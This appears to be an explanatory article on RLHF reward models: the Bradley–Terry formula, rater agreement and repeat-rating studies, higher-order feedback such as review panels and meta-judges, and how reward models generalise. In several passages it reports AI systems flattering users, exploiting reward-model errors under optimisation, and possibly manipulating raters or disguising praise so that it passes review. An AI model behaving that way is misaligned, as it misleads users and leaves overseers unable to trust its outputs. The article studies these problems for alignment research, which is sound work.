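# Does Feedback on Human Feedback Give Learned Reward Models a Stable Target?

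## What are reward models, and what is feedback on feedback?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an AI system's output a numerical score. Developers train it on human judgements of such outputs so that the score predicts what people would approve of, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard way to turn a language model, a program that has learned to continue text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

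The judgements used to train a reward model vary in quality. Raters disagree with one another, contradict themselves, and can rate an answer highly for its tone when its content doesn't deserve it. One proposed remedy is to collect feedback on the ratings, the raters or the rules for rating. This feedback on feedback might give the reward model a stable target, but it might also have the same problems, since it too comes from people or models.

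### From comparisons to a score

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula for the reward, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Good formulas are hard to write. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists systems that collected the reward without doing the job, including game-playing programs that quit early to avoid losing points. The alternative is to infer the goal from people's preferences, an approach the survey traces to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011.

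Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the idea work with large neural networks. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and said which behaviour they preferred. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a ready-made reward formula. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers for it to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the system's own answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons and trained the system to earn high scores from it. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with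 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The core method is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model, built on a language model with 72 billion parameters, that learns from human preference pairs in the same way.

The link between comparisons and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_X − r_Y)))

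Here X and Y are two answers to the same prompt, r_X and r_Y are the scores that the reward model gives them, P is the probability that a rater prefers X, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. P is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when X scores 1 point higher than Y, and 95% when X scores 3 points higher. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Solving for the score gap gives r_X − r_Y = ln(P / (1 − P)), which is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers X.

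Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices that raters actually made as probable as possible under the model. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from this that a reward model is a proxy and not an absolute measuring device.

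The last step is to train the AI system to score well, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the system may find outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes, a failure known as overoptimisation. Liu and colleagues write the goal as the average score minus τ times the drift, where τ (tau) sets the penalty's strength and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the drift. In the exact solution, the trained system's odds of giving X rather than Y equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r_X − r_Y)/τ), so a weak penalty turns a modest score gap into a strong preference.

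Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the system directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this does not solve the problem of combining different people's preferences. The method still learns a score implicitly, and it does not determine whose preferences count.

### A business plan and two panels

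Suppose a user asks an AI system to assess a business plan. Answer X praises the plan, while answer Y names a fatal flaw in it. If 70 of 100 raters prefer X, a reward model fitted only to these votes scores X higher than Y by ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85.

A review panel then decides that tone rather than substance swayed 50 of the votes for X and 5 of the votes for Y, and removes them. That leaves 20 votes for X and 25 for Y, so Y now leads instead of X. A second panel reviews the first panel's decision, finds it too strict, and restores 25 of the votes for X.

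| Stage | Votes for X | Votes for Y | Share preferring X | Score gap, r_X − r_Y | Factor on the odds of praise, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0.85 | about 4,800 |
| First panel | 20 | 25 | 44% | −0.22 | about 0.11 |
| Second panel | 45 | 25 | 64% | 0.59 | about 360 |

The two panels moved the target in opposite directions. The last column shows the effect under a weak penalty. An AI system that starts out undecided comes out of training almost certain to flatter in the first case, inclined to warn in the second, and inclined to flatter in the third. The second result is also statistically weak. With 45 votes left, the standard error of the gap is √(1/20 + 1/25) = 0.30, which is larger than the gap, and three votes changing sides would have reversed the sign of the gap.

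The numbers are invented, and a 70–30 split shouldn't be taken as typical. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users clearly prefer AI that validates them unconditionally, but the preference is weaker in actual training data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how much each answer in three collections of human comparisons agreed with the user. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common outcome in all three. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement does the most harm, the margin was 23.4 points in one collection and slightly negative in another.

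An assistant's flattery also doesn't prove that human ratings caused it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented model families at successive stages of training. Before any training on preferences, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. The example assumes only that tone can sway some votes and that nobody can tell which ones from the votes alone.

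### The target behind the votes

A reward model's target is what it ought to learn, as distinct from the ratings that serve as evidence of it. What the score gap estimates depends on that target. If the aim is to predict what raters like, 0.85 is the answer and the panels have spoiled good data. If the aim is to reward advice that serves the user, the votes are only evidence of which advice does that.

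The usual mathematics assumes that a stable target exists. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, it treats each vote between two answers as a noisy sample of a fixed probability that one beats the other. With enough votes, the noise averages out. They argue that this fails when something pushes many raters in the same direction. They suggest stress from paid raters' working conditions as one such influence, as a hypothesis to test, but the logic applies equally to tone. Suppose raters would split evenly between answers X and Y on content alone, but X's warmer tone wins over two in five of those who would otherwise choose Y. The expected result is then 70 to 30 in favor of X, however many people vote.

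There may also be no single target. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the researchers say they aligned their system to the preferences of a specific group, not to "human values" in general. *PEBS* (2026) adds that pooling everyone's votes into one score fits an average rater who matches no actual person.

### Four kinds of higher-order feedback

First-order feedback is a judgement of an output, such as "X is better than Y". Higher-order feedback can be about several things, and what it is about affects what happens to the data.

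The two panels rated judgements, one vote at a time. Researchers also rate judgements when they test automated evaluators. To test *Prometheus* (2023), a language model built to grade other models' answers, nine people read pairs of written evaluations, chose the better one in each pair and gave a reason. A language model can also do this rating. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys such meta-judges, which receive the prompt, the answers and another judge's evaluation, and then check or correct that evaluation.

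Rating a rater takes less work than rating each judgment, because one verdict covers all of that person's past and future judgments. Ouyang and colleagues hired only contractors who did well on a screening test. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses an algorithm to jointly estimate how reliable each rater is and what the right answers are, on the stated assumption that "a latent true preference exists". Filtering out raters can change the results substantially. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from a set of harm ratings, and the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. The consistent raters tended to see more harm, so the filter shifted the verdicts toward harm as well as removing noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering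 yields a better reward model.

People can also object to the standard raters are asked to apply. In the business-plan case, someone might argue that raters should say which answer leaves the user better informed, not which one they would rather receive. Changing the question could make all 100 votes obsolete. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect of changing the standard when the judge is a language model. They wrote pairs of grading rubrics, one emphasising a value such as supportiveness or empathy and the other suppressing it, and trained a small model under each. Models trained under the emphasising rubrics went along with claims that called for correction 2.95 percentage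 points more often than those trained under the suppressing rubrics. The effect was modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. When values were chosen at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

The remaining kind is approval or disapproval of one's own approval. For example, a rater might pick X because she enjoys the praise in it, notice this, and wish that praise did not influence her. She still likes X and need not change her vote, but she disapproves of liking it. If she reread the answers and switched to Y, that would be a new first-order judgement. Philosophers have long asked whether approval needs backing from further approval, and if so, where the chain ends.

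### Three senses of "stable"

A target can be stable in some respects but not others. *Repeatability* means that asking the same question again gets the same answer. If the first panel reviewed the same 100 votes again a month later and struck out a different 55, its verdict would not be repeatable, whether or not the second panel agreed with it.

*Convergence* means that adding another level of feedback no longer changes the result. The three gaps of 0.85, −0.22 and 0.59 have not converged, and three are too few to show whether later ones would. The second swing is about three-quarters the size of the first, and if every later swing shrank by the same factor, the gap would settle near 0.24. But the panels might instead alternate between severe and lenient indefinitely.

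*Robustness* means that the target stays the same when a system is optimised against it or can influence the people who judge. Suppose the panel strikes out votes for gushing answers. An AI system trained on the remaining votes could learn to praise bad plans in a sober, analytical voice, and votes for those answers would pass review. Kaufmann and colleagues report an unresolved dispute over whether RLHF gives systems an incentive to manipulate their human teachers or exploit the teachers' errors of judgement.

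The judges can adapt too, even with no AI system involved. In the Community Notes programme on the social platform X, volunteers rate the notes that other users attach to misleading posts. In September 2022 the platform began scoring raters by how often they agreed with a note's final status, and new contributors had to reach a minimum score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side of the platform's main divide then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved towards the middle. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, but people who had been active before the change shifted further than newcomers did, which fits the explanation that agreement rose partly because raters were reporting what they guessed the majority thought.

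*Correctness*, whether the target is the right one, is separate from all three. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researchers meant something else. Her answers are perfectly repeatable, so no test of consistency will reveal the mismatch. Convergence and robustness don't guarantee correctness either. If the gap did settle at 0.24, the process would have converged on recommending praise for a plan with a fatal flaw, and that recommendation could also be robust.

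### Two rival answers

One view is that higher levels of feedback correct the lower ones. A reviewer has more to work with than the original rater did, including the rater's verdict, often the reasons for it, and time to check for known faults such as being swayed by tone. Silva and colleagues think meta-judging is a promising route to more stable and trustworthy evaluation, and cite gains in accuracy over single judges.

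The rival view is that higher levels of feedback have the same defects as the levels below them. Reviewers come from the same population as raters, or from the same family of models, so whatever misled the raters may also mislead the reviewers. Silva and colleagues list shared bias among the unsolved problems of the method they recommend.

The numbers in the business plan example fit either view. The first panel kept 20 of the 70 votes for X (29%) and 25 of the 30 votes for Y (83%). A panel shifts the score gap by the logarithm of the ratio between those two shares, which is ln(0.286/0.833) = −1.07 in this case, so a panel that kept equal shares of both would leave the gap unchanged. A panel that correctly identified the votes swayed by tone would produce this shift, but so would a panel that happens to like blunt advice. Telling the two apart requires an external check, meaning evidence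 from outside the ratings under test, such as business plans whose outcomes the researchers already know.

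## How steady are people's ratings and their second thoughts?

A panel that reviews ratings can make them steadier only if its own verdicts vary less than the ratings do. Researchers have measured how often people agree with one another about AI answers and, less often, how consistent each person's judgments are a few days later. There is less evidence on whether people agree more after reconsidering.

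### How often two raters agree

Two people who compare the same pair of AI answers usually pick the same one 60% to 80% of the time. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a collection of 1,350 pairs of responses from AI agents that handle personal information, is near the top of that range, with 78.1% agreement on preferences. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement, above the 60% to 75% it uses for comparison. Agreement tends to be lower in older collections. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, and in HH-RLHF, an early public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, researchers and raters agreed 63% of the time. When Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, showed pairs from HH-RLHF to 50 new people, their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

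Agreement rates depend heavily on how one counts ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could call a tie. Two people gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time and picked opposite winners only 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

Raw agreement can also look better than it is when one answer is rare. The raters in *PrivacyAlign* marked whether each response omitted something, and they agreed 75.8% of the time, almost as often as on preferences. But they marked only 16.5% of responses this way, and two people who marked 16.5% at random would agree 0.165² + 0.835² = 72.4% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

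κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.12 for omissions and 0.61 for preferences.

### Asking the same person again

Two people may disagree because they want different things, but it's harder to explain that way why one person answers the same question differently on different days. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each question described two fictional patients and asked which of them should receive the only available kidney. Six of the 60 questions in each session appeared every time, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people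 in a first study and 52 in a second, where the patients differed in more complicated ways.

The second study repeated six cases. People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy cases, but departed from it 12% to 14% of the time on the three contested ones. For contested cases across both studies, the paper's summary gives a range of 10% to 18%, while its discussion gives 10% to 15%. Only 5 of the 52 people answered every repeated case the same way each time.

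In one contested case, people chose between two patients. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent, has waited 5 years and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited 3 years, could work longer hours and is obese. Patient A received 52.9% of all answers, so two strangers picked at random would disagree about half the time. If a person picks A with probability p, their answers on two occasions differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over people, using the mean stability of 86.4% and the spread that Boerstler and colleagues report, this probability is about 20%. So roughly two-fifths of the disagreement between strangers on this case comes from inconsistency within each person, and the rest comes from steady differences between people.

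The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible comparisons. Models of different people, each fitted to all of a person's sessions, agreed on 73.4%. Boerstler and colleagues find this small gap surprising, but the 79.6% probably understates how well people agree with themselves, because the single-session models had much less data to learn from. Even for an artificial participant that followed a fixed rule without error, the session models agreed only 88.6% of the time.

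Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found similar figures in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, also on kidney allocation. The 404 people they analysed, who each completed three to five sessions, changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time. Models fitted to a person's different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which suggests that some people's views were changing over time, not just varying around a fixed position. These 404 were a minority of the 1,227 people who had passed the attention checks, and they may have been steadier than those who left.

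Choosing between patients differs greatly from rating a chatbot, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test on AI answers. Ten people judged 75 pairs of answers to their own queries, then judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% for the 46 pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% for the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs, the difference could be chance, but Boerstler and colleagues found the same pattern with far more data. The closer two patients were in a person's own apparent priorities, the more often that person's answer changed.

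Some kinds of rating are steadier than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored how similar two responses were, with 5 as the top score, and scored some pairs again after a substantial delay. Every second score was within one point of the first. One point is a wide margin on such a short scale, but the result fits the idea that people are steadier when they describe two texts than when they say which they like.

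### Slips, values and answers made up on the spot

Some answers change because a rater misreads a line, clicks the wrong button or gets bored. In their second kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues asked people to confirm every choice, and people changed their choice in under 2% of trials. Misclicks therefore can't explain much of the 12% to 14%, although an immediate confirmation wouldn't catch a misreading the person hadn't noticed.

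A second look works well for correcting slips, because the item has a right answer. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging which stories resemble each other, used two or more raters per item. Two raters agreed on 831 of 1,237 items. Assuming that every item had a hidden true answer, the organisers estimated that each rater was right 78% of the time. If errors are also independent, two raters who agree are right about 93% of the time (0.78² / (0.78² + 0.22²)). When they disagree, a third rater who breaks the tie is right 78% of the time. These percentages all depend on a true answer that the organisers assumed but could not observe.

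A second look doesn't settle differences of value. Suppose one rater thinks founders need encouragement and another thinks they need warnings. Both can reread the two assessments of the business plan, find no mistake, and stand by their votes. Adding a hundred raters would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't close it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) argues that, for mental-health specialists who rated AI responses, better training or clearer rubrics might remove measurement error, but averaging cannot resolve a conflict between coherent clinical philosophies. A review panel that reports one verdict on such a question has taken a side. For this reason, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing each rater's votes. The preference dataset HelpSteer2, for example, first came out with only the mean scores of five raters and later added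 the individual scores.

Some raters may form a preference only when someone asks for one. Psychologists call such preferences constructed. Wu tested for this with a method from earlier research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched their choice. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then explained each choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report the switch in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

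Wu concludes that people form preferences while they are answering. But the explanation page showed one answer at a time, so someone with a real preference and a poor memory could also have missed the switch. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of what was going on, and some explanations matched the answer the person had originally chosen, so part of the first judgement had survived. The experiment casts more doubt on explanations than on preferences, because a reviewer who checked votes by reading the raters' reasons would often have approved sensible-sounding reasons for choices the raters never made.

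Votes can split because raters disagree with each other or because each rater's choices vary, and the difference matters a lot for a reward model. If 70% of votes go to X, 70% of people might steadily prefer X, or everyone might pick X 70% of the time. With one vote per person, the two cases look the same. Repeating questions can distinguish them, but most preference datasets record only one answer per rater to each question.

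### Should the target be preferences at all?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have been measuring preferences when they should be measuring the reasons behind them. A preference ranks two options but doesn't include the reason for the ranking. People prefer one answer to another because it is honest, kind or useful, and without those reasons a reward model has little basis for predicting what they would endorse in a new situation.

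They propose to model a decision in three steps. A person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, then commensurates them, meaning that she weighs the standards against one another, if she can, and finally decides. In the business-plan case, a rater might consistently judge that X is kinder and Y more useful. If she has no settled way to weigh kindness against usefulness, her vote can still change from one day to the next. Asking her again would reveal this instability, which lies only in the weighing.

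Sometimes people can't rank two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure life without political freedom. She may prefer neither and yet not regard them as equal. A single score per answer can't express this, because two scores are always either equal or ranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align AI systems with standards that suit the system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards.

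They also grant that a reward function is compact and works for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value off against another. There are other reasons to keep preferences as the target. Votes are easier to observe than the reasons behind them, and results from Wu's participants suggest that stated reasons can be worse evidence than the votes. Anyone who looks for something beneath the vote must also decide where to stop. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which shares the view that people construct preferences in interaction, points out that preferences come in layers and that it is unclear which layer should have authority.

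Disagreement between raters needn't count against using preferences as the target either. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep preferences as the target but replace the single reward model with a weighted group of them. They want the group to be calibrated, so that if 70% of raters prefer X to Y, models with 70% of the weight score X higher. They prove that a fairly small group can come close to this. For an average squared error of ε, the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many raters there are.

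This preserves the split without explaining it. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same percentages, so their method doesn't recover who believes what. They also assume that each rater has one fixed ordering of the answers. If 20 of the 70 votes for X came from people who would have voted for Y on another day, the group of reward models represents their mood that day as a settled opinion.

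### Do people agree more on reflection?

If people construct preferences from values, perhaps they should argue about the values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built a procedure for this and tried it on 500 Americans selected to match the country in age, sex and political affiliation. The procedure is a form of higher-order feedback because participants judged standards for answering rather than the answers themselves.

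Each participant picked one of three contentious requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. A version of GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. When a participant offered a slogan, it asked about choices they had made in life and what they had paid attention to. It then summarized the participant's value on a card, listing what someone with that value attends to when choosing.

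GPT-4 then wrote short stories about a fictional person who moved from one participant's value to another's. Other participants each read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser or answered "not sure." The researchers defined a new value as wiser than an old one in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered in the old one or balances it with other concerns. If a majority said the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. They call the resulting network a moral graph.

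The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. It contained one small cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the starting value, and the researchers left out another 4% or so of cases as unresolved conflicts. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place. In the abortion case, the value that women with relevant experience named most often rose to the top as more people took part, although the procedure had no information about who the experts were. It rose only when the ranking gave credit along chains of arrows, and slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

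Klingefjord and colleagues say that participants overwhelmingly converged on the direction of the arrows, but some of that agreement is built in, because an arrow appears only when a majority agrees. The near-absence of cycles is also weak evidence, because 100 arrows cover under 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of values, which leaves little room for contradictions to show up. Even if coin flips decided the arrows' directions, three values that were all connected to each other would form a cycle only one time in four.

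The stories are a bigger worry because the researchers designed them to make each move from one value to another look like a gain in wisdom. They list bias from GPT-4 among the study's limits, along with a sample drawn only from the United States. A second group could read stories about the same pairs of values with the direction reversed. If people approved of those too, the votes would reflect how GPT-4 wrote the stories more than what people value. Showing the same people the same stories a week later, as in the kidney studies, would also help.

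Other evidence on second thoughts is indirect. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) coded how published papers on language technology described the people who labelled their data. Two coders working alone agreed 79.2% of the time, and extensive discussion then settled all the remaining cases, a gain of about 21 points. But the team needed a single dataset at the end, and coders could check most of these questions against the papers, which isn't possible when people discuss a flattering answer.

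Response time is another rough measure of how much people thought about their answers. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues found average stability of 93.1% across all answers to repeated cases, and 92.1% among answers that took at least nine seconds. On contested cases, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They probably took longer because the question felt harder, so this doesn't show that thinking makes people less steady. But these results make carelessness a poor explanation for most of the instability.

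Keswani and colleagues studied the people whose answers changed. Some took fewer patient features into account over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of the questions about kidneys. For others, the changes looked random. None of these studies assigned some people to reflect and others not to, so none isolates the effect of reflection.

A model of moral learning could help explain why reflection might unite some people and not others. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory*, describe a person's morality as the weights they place on the welfare of relatives, members of their group and strangers. A learner, such as a child, infers other people's weights from what they do, then adjusts its own according to two meta-values, or values about what to value. External alignment moves the learner toward the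 values of the people it cares about, and internal alignment moves it toward consistency with its own attachments and feelings.

In a simplified example, a child's two parents give strangers a weight of 0.2 and her teacher gives them 0.8. If she cares about all three equally, external alignment brings her to the average, 0.4. If she cares about the teacher as much as both parents together, she ends up at 0.5. A close friendship with an outsider could then raise the weight further through internal alignment, because her rule about strangers would clash with what she feels for her friend. Two children with the same evidence and equally careful thought can end up with different values because they listen to different people. The same would apply to two reviewers who reconsider a vote with different mentors in mind. The model is theoretical. It doesn't measure how far real people move, and it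 takes their meta-values as given.

### Steady answers and right answers

The kidney studies suggest that people usually give the same answer again on easy questions, but noticeably less often on close ones. A developer could respond by keeping only the steady answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does something like this by leaving out the "slightly better" votes and using 291 clear ones. The remaining data are more repeatable but less informative about difficult choices. Boerstler and colleagues note that answers to difficult cases are the best evidence of where a person's preference switches from one option to the other.

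Keeping only the steady raters has a different drawback. Keswani and colleagues found that people whose choices drew on more features of the patients gave less stable answers. Someone who looks only at the waiting list will answer the same way every time, while someone who weighs eight considerations will sometimes weigh them differently. Filtering for consistency therefore favours people with simple rules, whether or not the rules are good. It also penalises anyone who changed their mind for a good reason. Keswani and colleagues ask which answer an AI system should follow when a person's view changes, and they think it depends on whether the person learned something or just got tired, which can't be determined from the votes alone.

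Biases can be steady too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects findings that raters reward qualities they weren't asked to judge. For example, they overestimate how factual assertive answers are, and reward models that learn from human judgements favour longer answers. If a rater consistently favours confident prose, asking them to rate the same answers again won't reveal the bias. For business plans, a record of which companies failed might reveal it. There is no such record for kidney allocation, so judgements can only be compared with other judgements.

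## How do reward models generalise from human judgements?

Even consistent raters rate only the answers they see. A reward model must also score answers that nobody has rated, and many scoring rules can fit the same ratings.

Imagine that a developer collects votes on assessments of sound business plans. In each pair, one answer is accurate, polite and long, and the other is none of these. Accuracy and politeness go together here because praise is the accurate verdict on a good plan. Raters pick the first answer 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2. Let the reward model compute its score as

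r = a × accurate + b × polite + c × long

where each quality counts as 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. The votes fix the sum, a + b + c = 2, but not how it divides. The division starts to matter when a user submits a flawed plan. Answer X is now polite, long and wrong, answer Y is accurate, blunt and short, and the gap between them is b + c − a.

| Weights (a, b, c) | Predicted share for the better answer, sound plans | Score gap, r_X − r_Y, flawed plan | Predicted share preferring X, flawed plan |
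|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only (2, 0, 0) | 88% | −2 | 12% |
| Politeness only (0, 2, 0) | 88% | 2 | 88% |
| Length only (0, 0, 2) | 88% | 2 | 88% |
| Equal parts (⅔, ⅔, ⅔) | 88% | 0.67 | 66% |

More votes on sound plans would give a more precise estimate of the sum but wouldn't show how it divides. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls this reward confusion, meaning that limited preference data can't separate the true reward from wrong alternatives. Holding back some of the votes for testing wouldn't help either, because all four rules would predict them equally well. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) therefore tests reward models both on unseen pairs from the source they learned from and on pairs from other sources with different prompts, response styles and rating procedures.

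If the votes don't determine which rule a reward model learns, other influences do, including the language model that the developer starts from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models trained on different base models with the same source and quantity of preference data, and finds that they still differ in the values they favour. So some of what a reward model rewards comes from neither the raters nor anyone who reviews them.

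### Which features do models pick up?

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested language models on a problem much like the one with the business plans. Each model read 5, 20 or 40 choices by a fictional user who always preferred one pairing of a value and a surface feature to another, such as avoiding harm in formal language to justice in informal language. The test question then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would follow the value or the style. The nine models followed the value 30% of the time on average, and all nine scored below the 50% expected by chance. More examples made almost no difference, as one would expect when each example repeats the same pairing.

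The 30% measures which rule the models tend to follow when the user's choices fit both equally well, so it isn't an error rate. Ashkinaze and colleagues call their perfect pairing of value and style a worst case, and they acknowledge that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. They tested language models that read examples in a prompt, not reward models trained on ratings, and those language models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 among them) are no longer current.

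Their follow-up experiments are more relevant to feedback about feedback. Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the rate only to 33%. Having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they kept mentioning the surface features in their reasoning. But when the researchers told the models which values the choices embodied, the models matched options to values with high accuracy. That task was easier, since no surface feature pointed to a different answer. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer helps a model more by naming the value behind a vote than by only asking it to look past the style.

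Length is the best-documented surface feature in reward models trained on human votes, and the raters are part of the cause. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* compared what people said they valued in AI answers with what they rewarded, and found that their choices were most strongly associated with length, which the survey of their priorities hadn't asked about. Training can then exaggerate such habits. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) examined two preference datasets and found that reward models memorise details with no causal link to preference, such as the quirks of the system that wrote an answer, and apply simple features too broadly to pairs they haven't seen. Using a bigger model may not help. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared public reward models that differed about tenfold in size and found that they favoured sycophantic answers on a similar share of prompts.

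Removing length from the score is not enough either. In the business-plan example, setting c to 0 leaves a + b = 2, and the politeness-only rule still fits perfectly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this happens in practice, and that correcting for length is most likely to push optimisation towards sycophancy and expressed confidence. A developer could also penalise agreement. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the largest margins in favour of agreeable answers often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so penalising all agreement would discard good evidence as well as bad.

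Reward models do much better on some benchmark tasks than on others. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer among four, so guessing earns 25%. The best model in the paper's results averaged 84.1 out of 100 across six domains. It scored 98.4 at picking the on-topic answer but only 66.3 at checking precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter u. One domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, a good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores.

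Shortcuts may partly explain some of the high scores. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the benchmark for surface cues that predict the right answer and found many. In the safety domain, apologetic refusals predicted the label every time they appeared. Length and formatting were the main cues for off-topic answers. The search found no usable cue in precise instructions, the domain where the best model did worst. Cues that inflate the other scores would produce this pattern, though that domain may simply be harder. Scores are lower on *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adjust to users with different preferences. The best of 24 models chose correctly between two answers 69.97% of the time.

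Benchmark accuracy also doesn't reliably predict how well a reward model works as a training signal. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. RewardBench 2 better predicts how well a reward model will pick the best of several answers. But Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning results can drop sharply when the reward model and the model being trained come from different base models.

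### Small errors under strong optimisation

A reward model can be nearly perfect on average and still mislead a system that trains against it. Suppose it scores 999 in 1,000 of a system's answers correctly and gives the remaining one an absurdly high score. If the system writes 100 answers and submits the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling, it will submit a wrongly scored answer about 10% of the time. This rises to 63% with 1,000 answers and 99% with 5,000, even though the reward model's error rate stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses the term "reward-model generalisation gap" for the difference between accuracy on the original answers and accuracy on the answers that optimisation favours.

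*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts a theorem to the same effect, proved in 2023 by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. They showed that for simple reward functions, the standard fit converges on the true reward as comparisons accumulate, but a system trained on this fit can still fail. A pessimistic version, which scores answers cautiously when the data leave their quality uncertain, succeeds if the data cover the relevant answers well enough.

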